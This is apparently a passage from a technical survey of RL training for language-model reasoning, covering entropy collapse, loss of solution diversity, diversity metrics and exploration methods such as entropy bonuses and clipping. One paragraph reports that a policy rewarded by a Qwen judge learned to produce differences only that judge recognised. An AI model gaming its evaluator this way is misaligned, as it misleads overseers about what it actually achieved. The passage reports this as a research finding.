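| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, coverage fell from about a third of all solutions to a ninth. Over the same period, the average number of correct responses per problem rose from about 16 to 91, so the policy was repeating a smaller set of solutions more often. Pass@1 rose 5.6-fold over these steps. Zhou and Li describe the rise as more than fiftyfold, which is right if one starts from step 25 or earlier.

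The base model's coverage was even lower than the final policy's, largely because under 3% of its outputs had a valid format. The policy in the PPO run therefore lost solutions that it had begun to produce during training, but there was no net loss relative to the base model.

The early gains in accuracy seem to come with little loss of coverage across the GRPO checkpoints. On a separate set of 300 problems with 64 responses each, pass@1 rose from 14.2% at step 25 to 32.1% at step 100, while coverage rose from 0.358 to 0.385. Coverage then fell to 0.258 by step 450. This fits the overtraining account, in which most of the narrowing happens late in training.

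The problems that the PPO policy stopped solving account for only part of the decline in coverage. On the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage still fell from 0.564 to 0.286. Sampling temperature does not explain the decline either, because the best of 20 decoding settings raised the late policy's coverage to only 0.194 and lowered pass@1 to 23.8%.

### Lost ability or lost access

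A policy can miss a solution because it never starts on that route, or because it starts and then gets the arithmetic wrong. To separate the two, Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for instance, the opening "4 ×" can lead to 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or to 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. For an opening b,

P(solve through b) = P(open with b) × P(finish correctly, given b).

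The first factor is access and the second is execution.

During PPO training, valid solutions lost much more probability per token at the opening than later on. Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by a solver and computed how likely each token was under the policy at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 up to the first operator, which divides the probability by about 90. After the operator it fell by 0.28, which divides the probability by 1.3. The drop in log-probability was 16 times larger at the opening. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

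These ratios overstate the contrast, because more tokens come after the operator than before it. Summed over whole segments, the PPO drops were 8.5 and 3.1. Zhou and Li attribute the largest drop to the token that picks the first number, but in their breakdown by position the drop occurs three tokens before the operator, where it may partly reflect formatting.

The second test ended the prompt with an opening the policy rarely used, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and the policy wrote the rest. At step 275 of the PPO run, the share of responses that reached a correct solution in the chosen family was 0.018 without the opening and 0.212 with it.

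Some of that increase is automatic, since the supplied opening already puts the response in the right family. It is more informative to compare the result with picking the remaining arithmetic at random, which would have succeeded about 7% of the time, and with the same kind of prompt at step 50, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. So the policy became better at finishing these solutions while it was starting fewer of them. The GRPO run showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with completion from a supplied opening rising from 13.1% to 18.8% over training.

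The clearest cases are 28 openings that the PPO policy used at least 5% of the time at step 50 and never in 320 responses at step 275. When the prompt supplied these openings, the later policy finished correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the earlier one. Training had stopped the policy from starting these routes without reducing its ability to complete them. Counting samples can't show this, because the count is zero whether the policy can't complete a solution or never starts it.

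The ability was much weaker on a larger set of problems, where the late policy finished only 8.7% of the time across 276 unused openings. On problems with four numbers, it finished 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random arithmetic. Problems with three numbers are easier to finish because only two numbers remain after the opening. The test also used openings that a solver had confirmed could work, and someone using the model would rarely have that information.

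### A partial repair from an earlier checkpoint

If the late policy can still finish abandoned solutions, restoring some of its earlier behavior should recover them. Zhou and Li replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 PPO policy with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. On 100 problems with 64 responses each, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, a relative gain of 37%. Pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, which could be noise.

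Asking the policy for a different valid method raised coverage by only 0.014, and forcing a different first operator didn't help. Drawing half of the responses from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211, but pass@1 fell to 16.1%.

Interpolating the weights takes little compute for anyone who has kept an early checkpoint, but it recovers only a modest share of what was lost. The recovery is also weak evidence that the problem lies at the opening of the response, because averaging the weights affects every token.

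Supervised training on several solutions per problem kept far more of them. Trained on up to four solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 33.3%. With one solution per problem, it reached 0.471 and 12.0%, almost exactly the same as the GRPO run at step 25. The advantage therefore seems to come more from showing the model several solutions than from avoiding reinforcement learning. It also may not last. When Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO, its entropy fell to 0.085 within 500 steps.

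### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so for these problems Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation across responses. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on six benchmarks from school word problems to AIME. Entropy was 30% lower after training at 7 billion parameters and 41% lower at 14 billion. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose from 75.4% to 76.0% for the smaller model and stayed at 77.4% for the larger one. The models' first calculations had therefore become less varied without reducing the overall share of problems they could solve.

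For example, in one word problem, Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The 7B base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 responses, and in 53 of them it set up the equation (2x + 15) − 5 = 110.

As in Countdown, the trained 7B model could usually finish a solution when given a first calculation that its base model had used but it no longer did. When Zhou and Li supplied such calculations, it reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. But a first calculation only roughly represents a strategy, and hundreds of tokens may follow it, compared with six to ten in Countdown. In another Countdown test, the late policy's advantage at finishing shrank as more of the calculation remained, so lost access probably explains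 less of the narrowing on long problems.

The narrowing also doesn't happen in every model. OLMo-3 7B had supervised and preference training before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its first-calculation entropy fell only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.14, while its pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3%. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in both its data and its training history, so the comparison doesn't show why its entropy fell so little.

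### Measuring diversity without a complete list

The cheapest substitutes for coverage compare wording. Bigram distance is the share of two-word sequences, among all those in two responses, that the responses do not have in common. DIVER, an exploration method from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, uses BLEU, a standard score for overlapping word sequences. In a group of G rollouts, the textual diversity of rollout i is

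TD(i) = (1/(G − 1)) × Σ (1 − BLEU(i, j)),

where the sum runs over the other rollouts j.

A problem from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, shows how such measures go wrong. A triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the line that bisects the angle at C meets AB at D. How long is CD? Here are condensed versions of three correct solutions:

1. By the angle bisector theorem, AD = 5 and DB = 4. The length formula then gives CD = √160.
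2. Since D divides AB in the ratio of the adjacent sides, the parts are 5 and 4. Substituting into the formula for a bisector's length, we get 4√10.
3. By the angle bisector theorem, AD = 5 and DB = 4. The law of cosines then gives CD = √160.

Solutions 1 and 2 use the same method, but they share only one of their 45 distinct two-word sequences ("5 and"), which gives a distance of 0.98. Solutions 1 and 3 use different tools for the main step, but their distance is only 0.30.

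When a problem has several valid outputs, counting distinct correct answers measures variety without being affected by wording. *SetPO* (2026), which also uses Countdown, counts the problems for which a model gives at least two different correct solutions. *MS-TTRL* (2026) treats coverage of valid outcomes separately from variety in reasoning. But if a mathematics problem has only one answer, counting distinct final answers can detect variety only among mistakes.

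DIVER's other measure, equational diversity, is the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in no other rollout of the group. The prose doesn't affect this measure, but a rearranged equation can still count as new.

Embedding distance turns each response into a vector and measures the angle between vectors. Correct solutions restate the same conditions and share much of their setup, which can hide a difference in method. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, try to remove that shared material first. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and a second model turns each step into a vector. For a shorter solution with m steps and a longer one,

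RPD = (1/m) × Σ d(i),

where d(i) is the cosine distance from step i of the shorter solution to the closest step of the longer one. A more detailed retelling of the same method should score low, because each step has a close match.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the constant term of a sum of two products of polynomials. One solution multiplies everything out, and the other multiplies only the constant terms. Among all the pairs they measured, this one ranked at the 44th percentile by distance between embeddings of the full texts and at the 87th by Reasoning Path Divergence.

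Ju and colleagues then used each measure to pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems, and asked a language model whether the two strategies differed. It judged them different in 53% of the pairs picked using Reasoning Path Divergence, 48% using embeddings of summaries, 40% using embeddings of full texts and 27% of those picked at random. With 100 problems, the five-point lead over summary embeddings could easily be due to chance.

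In a harder test, Lee and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 judge group correct solutions by approach, then checked whether each measure gave a higher score to a set with one more approach. Bigram distance, BLEU, distinct equations, embeddings and Reasoning Path Divergence all usually scored two approaches higher than one, but they were much less reliable for two versus three or three versus four. In comparisons of single pairs, Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than bigram distance.

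The judge is only an approximation. It matched human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, while the human annotators agreed with one another on 80%. They agreed on 91% of the algebra pairs but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

The judges' instructions also differ, so their scores are not comparable. Lee and colleagues' judge merges solutions when the difference is unclear. The prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) counts solutions that share an approach as different if their crucial intermediate steps differ. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) has GPT-5.4 score sets of 32 responses from 0 to 10, partly on differences in the order of steps.

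Another option is to compare a model's strategies with those that people have published. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 217 human strategies for 80 competition problems. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 95% to 100% of the problems, but when asked for several strategies per problem, each produced only 110 to 184 valid ones in total. Together, the models also found 50 strategies missing from the human list, so such a list can't provide a complete denominator as Countdown does.

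Whether an exploration method appears to work depends partly on how diversity is measured. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times each with plain GRPO and with both versions of DIVER, then counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct responses. The base model averaged 2.30 approaches, GRPO 1.71, DIVER with textual diversity 1.61 and DIVER with equational diversity 1.75. The differences among the trained models are within the variation between runs. But DIVER's own measures of diversity held up during training, and about 81% of the later gain in textual diversity came from more varied wording within the same approach. The test used only problems that every 3B model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so DIVER might still preserve approaches on harder ones.

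Rewarding the judge's verdict directly didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues gave DIVER a bonus based on how a Qwen judge grouped the rollouts. According to a separate GPT judge, the resulting policies used between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches, compared with 1.79 for a policy trained with plain GRPO. In the run they followed most closely, the count fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to the GPT judge, which suggests that the policy learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge recognised.

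## Entropy bonuses and clipping: keeping the policy random

If training stops a policy from starting its rarer solutions, an obvious remedy is to keep its choice of next token random. Many exploration methods for RLVR try to do this, measuring randomness by entropy. They usually slow entropy collapse, but their effect on accuracy and pass@k varies a lot between experiments.

### Why the updates lower entropy

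Suppose a policy begins its responses to the nested-root equation with "Let" 90% of the time and "Square" 10% of the time. If responses that begin with "Let" pass more often, training makes that word even more common, and entropy falls. If those that begin with "Square" pass more often, the split becomes more even, and entropy rises.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Apple, derive a formula for this. If each token's logit can move independently, a small update with learning rate α changes the entropy at one point in a response by about

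ΔH ≈ −α Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a),

where the sum runs over all tokens a, A(a) is the advantage of choosing a, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. The sum is a weighted covariance between log-probability and advantage. If "Let" leads to a pass 50% of the time and "Square" 30%, it comes to +0.007, so entropy falls. Swapping the two pass rates gives −0.007. A pretrained model already tends to give better tokens a higher probability, so the covariance is usually positive.

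Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one raises it. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewards mostly lower entropy and penalties mostly raise it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the update left out penalized tokens (those with negative advantages), entropy ended at 0.015, close to plain GRPO's 0.018. When it left out rewarded tokens (those with positive advantages), entropy ended at 0.88.

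Reusing rollouts makes entropy fall faster. When Jin and colleagues made one update per batch of rollouts instead of four, entropy ended at 0.118. But a single update per batch doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model this way, and entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

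Rounding can also contribute to entropy collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format, and Petrenko and colleagues show that this inflates the ratio ρ on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, which makes it harder for rare tokens to become more likely. The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when they removed it and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Some of the collapses in earlier papers may therefore be software artifacts.

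### A curve linking entropy and accuracy

The best-known claim about entropy in RLVR dates from 2025. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty and fitted the curve

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Accuracy can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. On this account a policy buys accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it runs out. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain.

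Later experiments show that accuracy can improve without a large loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting value, and the policy reached an average of 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO, which ended with almost no entropy. Low entropy doesn't rule out good accuracy either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, and the 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for DAPO, the best method on that benchmark.

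The covariance estimate from Cui and colleagues explains why entropy tends to fall, but it is poor at predicting which tokens will lose entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate with the measured change in token-level entropy on three models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. Their own formula, which also uses the entropy at each position, reached a correlation of about 0.4.

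### The entropy bonus and its problem with language

The traditional way to keep a policy random is to add entropy to the training objective:

J = J(GRPO) + γ × H̄,

where H̄ is the average next-token entropy and γ is a fixed weight. Outside language models this bonus has a long history, including a theorem that links it to robustness under certain conditions.

An entropy bonus suits language badly because at most points in a response only a few of the 100,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary make sense. If one token is right and the policy gives it all the probability, moving 1% of that probability to a single alternative raises entropy by 0.056, while spreading the same 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens raises it by 0.171. The bonus therefore rewards spreading probability over mostly nonsensical tokens about three times as much as moving it to one sensible alternative.

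Small probabilities of sampling a harmful token also compound over a long response. If 1% of the probability goes to harmful tokens at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.

The verifier's reward counteracts this, so the result depends heavily on γ. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with γ from 0.0001 to 0.1. Increasing γ raised accuracy on a hard set of competition problems but lowered it on GSM8K. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and responses became much longer.

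The exact bonus also takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Zhang and colleagues note that most recent RLVR recipes leave the bonus out.

### A higher upper clipping limit

DAPO keeps entropy up without an extra term by raising the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8, a change known as Clip-Higher. GRPO's usual limit of 20% growth stops a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but never affects a token at 0.90, which can't grow that much. If a rare token hits the limit in ten successive batches, its probability can grow from 0.01 to 0.118 with Clip-Higher, compared with 0.062 under the usual limit.

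Xu and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by adding up the effects of the clipped tokens. The upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have lowered it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by switching off each limit. The method can't help when training makes only one update per batch, because ρ is then always 1.

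In experiments by Jin and colleagues, Clip-Higher raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54 and average pass@64 from 71.3% to 73.8%, while pass@1 fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Loosening the lower limit instead cut pass@64 to 67.8%.

Entropy can also rise too far. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and saw entropy spike between steps 10 and 80, then stay high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. Early in training, the uncertain points in a response were often words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Later they were mostly "so" and "let", so high entropy did not mean varied reasoning.

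Lowering the upper clipping limit doesn't remove the plateau, which Wu and colleagues found at every setting they tried. AIME 2024 accuracy was 32.3% with a limit of 1.20, 40.6% with 1.26 and about 39.7% with 1.28. They call the effect of tuning marginal, but the highest score is eight points above the lowest.

They trace the spike to penalties on failing responses and change the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward. With their setting, the policy trains only on the passing responses to problems it solves at most 60% of the time, and only on the failing responses to easier problems. For example, when two of eight rollouts pass, the six failures get an advantage of zero, so they can no longer raise entropy.

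### Adjusting the bonus during training

A fixed weight on the entropy bonus can't adjust when entropy starts to collapse or explode. Jin and colleagues describe a feedback rule from the 2025 technical report on Skywork Open Reasoner 1, an open reasoning model. The rule applies the bonus only while entropy is below a target. The bonus's weight grows by a fixed amount at each step when entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount at each step when it is above.

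The rule's performance depends on the entropy target. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a target of 0.2 gave a pass@1 of 43.1% and a pass@64 of 72.1%. Setting the target to the model's starting entropy of 0.37 raised these to 45.4% and 73.8%, both above GRPO's scores.

According to Jin and colleagues, the training of QwenLong-L1.5, an open model for long inputs, drops failing responses from the update depending on the current entropy. Penalizing failing responses mostly raises entropy, so dropping them should lower it, which is the opposite of an entropy bonus's effect.

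Zhang and colleagues found starting entropies from about 0.07 to 1.44 across combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, so the same target can be strict in one run and loose in another. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets the target as a fraction of the starting entropy. It also gives harder problems a larger bonus:

λ = α × max(0, c − g) / c,

where g is the share of the group's responses that pass, c is a cutoff, and feedback adjusts α to keep entropy near the target. With c = 0.5, a problem that fails in all eight rollouts gets the full weight, one with two passes gets half, and one with four or more gets none. For the group that failed completely, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the policy learns only to be less certain.

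On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.1% pass@1 when trained with AER, compared with 43.9% with plain GRPO. Its pass@32 was 72.5% with AER and 64.0% with GRPO. For Qwen3-8B-Base, AER raised pass@1 from GRPO's 46.0% to 55.4%, and pass@32 from 66.0% to 76.0%. The base models' pass@32 was 61.5% for the 4B model and 66.6% for the 8B model, so plain GRPO improved it slightly for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one.

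### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, observed that entropy is higher at words that steer the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. They therefore add a term to each token's advantage,

A′ = A + min(α × H, |A| / κ),

where H is the entropy at that position and, in their GRPO runs, α = 0.4 and κ = 2. A token in a passing response with an advantage of 1.73 gets 2.13 if its entropy is 1. A token in a failing response with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.29, because the cap limits the extra term to half the original size.

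Unlike the entropy bonus it resembles, this term does not reward the policy for staying uncertain, because the update treats H as a fixed number. It gives a passing response extra reinforcement where the policy was uncertain, which tends to make the policy more certain there. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it. Hao and colleagues found that the term could also speed up an entropy collapse that had already begun.

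Even so, Cheng and colleagues report gains at large k. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, pass@256 rose from 46.7% with GRPO to 56.7%, a difference of three problems, but remained below the base model's 66.7%. Pass@1 rose from 11.9% to 12.6%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 rose from 57.4% to 63.6% on AIME 2025, above the base model's 50.7%, but fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on AIME 2024.

The Qwen2.5-7B comparison uses a weak baseline. GRPO raised the model's pass@1 on MATH500 only from 54.4% to 55.3%, whereas Cui and colleagues reached 78.8% with GRPO on the same model. The responses also became longer, so the gains may come from more reasoning per attempt rather than more varied attempts.

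### The same methods in different experiments

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which target the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for running their code, gives scores for both.

Several other teams have since tested these methods. The table gives GRPO's average accuracy in percent and each method's difference from it in percentage points. Second figures, where given, are for pass@64 (Jin and colleagues) or pass@32 (Zhang and colleagues). The benchmarks differ between teams, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

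| Experiment | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Entropy in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | – |
| verl, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 | – |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 / 71.3 | −1.0 / +2.5 | 0.0 / +4.6 | −1.5 / +3.2 | +0.6 / −0.3 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | – | −1.7 | – | −1.9 |
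| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9 / 64.0 | +1.4 / −0.1 | +6.2 / +6.6 | +1.7 / +4.6 | −3.2 / −1.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0 / 66.0 | +5.3 / +8.5 | +9.0 / +9.2 | +2.4 / +6.5 | +0.3 / −2.4 |

The effect on ordinary accuracy is unpredictable. With Clip-Cov, it ranges from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 9.0. Pass@k changes more consistently, rising in eight of nine comparisons with Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and falling in all three with the entropy term in the advantage, which doesn't preserve entropy. These results give decent support to the diversity hypothesis at k = 32 and 64, though none of them measures the number of distinct solutions.

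Plain GRPO with one update per batch may be a simpler way to get some of the same benefit. When Jin and colleagues ran it, pass@64 was 74.4%, about the same as KL-Cov's, and pass@1 was 44.1%.

Clip-Cov can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, which left little signal for recovery. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on its author's training runs, also concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

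### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that steer entropy towards its starting value. Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO) replaces the advantage A with

A′ = A − β × L,

where L is the token's log-probability relative to the average, as before. Rare tokens have a negative L, so a positive β raises their advantage. One version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it needs only the log-probability of the token that the policy actually sampled. That removes the memory cost but not the objection about nonsense tokens.

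The tested version, REPO-R, makes the adjustment depend on the verifier's result. It multiplies a positive advantage by 1 − ζ log π and a negative one by 1 + ζ log π. With ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 23% more reinforcement in a passing response and 23% less penalty in a failing one, while a token at 0.90 changes by about half a percent. A rare harmful token in a failing response is therefore still penalized. The software doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above, eventually reversing its sign if entropy stays too high.

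ADAPO applies the same idea to DAPO's upper clipping limit. The limit starts at 1.28 and stays between 1.20 and 1.32. It rises when entropy is too low and falls when entropy is too high.

The tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out tasks in simulated apps, and AIME with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, along with the change in entropy from the start of training. RLOO is a simpler algorithm related to GRPO that makes one update per batch.

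| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67 | 46 | −57% | 51 | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 71 | 49 | +27% | – | – |
| REPO-R | 73 | 54 | +7% | 49 | +117% |
| DAPO | 73 | 52 | +298% | 43 | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78 | 58 | +102% | 46 | +198% |
| RLOO | 77 | 61 | −36% | 53 | +28% |

On AppWorld, every method that kept more entropy than GRPO also performed better. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the entropy a policy keeps throughout training matters more than the entropy it has at the end. But RLOO lost over a third of its entropy and performed about as well as ADAPO, so a policy doesn't need to keep all of its entropy to do well.

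On AIME, by contrast, accuracy was lower the more entropy rose across the five methods. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 had already been trained so much for AIME that there was little left to explore. That could explain a lack of gains, but not why DAPO scored eight points below GRPO. Excess entropy is a more natural explanation for that gap, especially with a tight limit on response length.

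The starting model also matters. With the older Qwen2.5-32B, the policy kept its entropy on AppWorld when trained with a close relative of GRPO and lost it when trained with RLOO, whereas the pattern with Qwen3 was the reverse. Success rates on the normal test were all between 72% and 75%. Petrenko and colleagues don't report pass@k for any of these runs, so the results provide little evidence for or against the diversity hypothesis.

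### Training the policy again on a new task

The Apple study also comes closer to testing a distribution shift. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R, then continued training on AppWorld. They also ran the two stages in the opposite order. In both orders, the policies trained with GRPO did worse in the second stage, while those trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R started that stage with more entropy and kept exploring.

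This supports a narrower claim than robustness, because it concerns how well a policy can learn a new task, and users don't retrain a model before asking it a new kind of question. The description also suggests that each policy continued with the algorithm it had started with. If so, GRPO's poor second stage may partly reflect GRPO itself, which also did worse than the other two algorithms on AppWorld from a fresh start. Using one algorithm for every second stage would separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the algorithm.

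Jin and colleagues tested policies on new tasks without retraining them. After training on mathematics alone, the plain GRPO policy solved 12.4% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench at the first attempt, compared with 5.9% for Clip-Higher, 7.9% for Clip-Cov, and 6.3% for the adaptive bonus with the higher target. All of them beat the base model's 3.6%. Given 64 attempts at each problem, however, the trained policies all solved between 32% and 35%. The more random policies could apparently solve nearly as many problems but made more errors, and one error can make a program fail. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov were one or two points ahead of GRPO at the first attempt.

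Entropy may matter more for the model's confidence, which the verifier does not check. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher probability than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A small entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a negative bonus made it worse.

### Why lowering entropy or rewarding at random can help

Several teams have raised models' scores by training them to be more certain, which suggests that losing entropy is not always harmful. Others have raised mathematics scores with rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

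Part of the explanation is that a base model's most common answer is often the right one. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the right answer to 57%, without any information from a verifier. If a wrong answer had 40% and the right one 20%, the same sharpening would lower the right one to 14%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the model becomes less likely to solve the harder problems.

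In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR), Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when a model is trained on random rewards, clipping introduces a bias that lowers entropy and makes the model more confident. A random reward favours no particular token, so its updates should roughly cancel out, but clipping blocks some updates and not others.

They also found that minimizing entropy is not enough to improve performance, so sharpening can't fully explain the gains. Another suspected cause is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in earlier training. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, and offer a model of how misaligned rewards could improve performance. Either way, a higher pass@1 after RLVR doesn't by itself show that the policy learned from the verifier, let alone that it found a new solution by exploring.

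## Rewarding rare answers and unusual hidden states

Entropy bonuses and looser clipping keep individual token choices random, regardless of what those tokens lead to. A bonus can instead depend on the finished response, rewarding an unusual answer or way of reasoning. Two such methods for GRPO measure how unusual a response is, one by counting final answers and the other by comparing vectors that the network computes as it processes each response.

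### Narrowing that spreads from one problem to another

Before designing a bonus, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) examines how training affects problems the policy has not yet solved. It treats a training run as a way of drawing samples. A policy that gives 16 answers per question in each epoch has given 800 per question after 50 epochs, which can be compared with 800 from the base model. The paper makes this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and on 3,840 problems from DAPO's training set.

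The comparison tests whether training on some questions affects the policy's success on others. A question counts as solved once the policy has answered it correctly once. Until then, every rollout fails, so GRPO's advantages for that question are all zero. If training on some questions had no effect on the others, the policy would solve new questions at the base model's rate. It solved them faster at first and more slowly later, and ended with fewer solved than the base model. Training on some questions seems to have helped with others early on and hurt later.

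The policy also gave fewer distinct final answers than the base model on questions that remained unsolved. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. Part of the difference in answer counts may arise because the two models left different questions unsolved. The base model eventually solved more, so its remaining questions were probably harder, and harder questions tend to attract more kinds of wrong answer. This problem doesn't affect the count of solved questions.

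*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) supports the finding with a different measurement. During training, the policy gave lower and lower probability to correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell while average accuracy rose. The drop in probability is weaker evidence than the slowdown in solving, because a policy that had only changed its writing style would also show it.

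### Counting final answers

Two full responses almost never match, but final answers often do. In the sampling experiment, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over a large number of attempts. That makes simple counting possible again. Song and colleagues change the advantage A of a rollout to

A′ = A + c × min(1, 1/√N),

where N is the number of times the policy has given that final answer to that question, and c is 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. An answer with a count of 1 gets a bonus of 1, one with a count of 4 gets 0.5, and one with a count of 100 gets 0.1.

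The method adds the bonus to the advantage after the group comparison, so dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel the bonus's weight. When every rollout in a group fails, the usual advantages are zero and only the bonus drives the update, though its effect is small. The bonus applies to the reasoning tokens but not to the final answer, because otherwise the policy could earn it by attaching a random number to the same reasoning.

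Bonuses of this kind come from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for choosing among options with noisy rewards. An option that has given two low rewards may have done so by chance, so it is worth trying again. A verifier's scores don't have this noise, so if the answer 0 fails once on the nested-root equation, it will always fail. Yet the formula still gives the policy a small bonus for giving that answer a hundredth time. This may explain why the plain bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test scores.

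Song and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the bonus, so that common answers lose reward. One version, UCB-Mean, subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group. This can still reward a common answer if the others in the group are even more common. For example, if seven rollouts give an answer with a count of 400 and the eighth gives one with a count of 100, the eighth gets +0.05.

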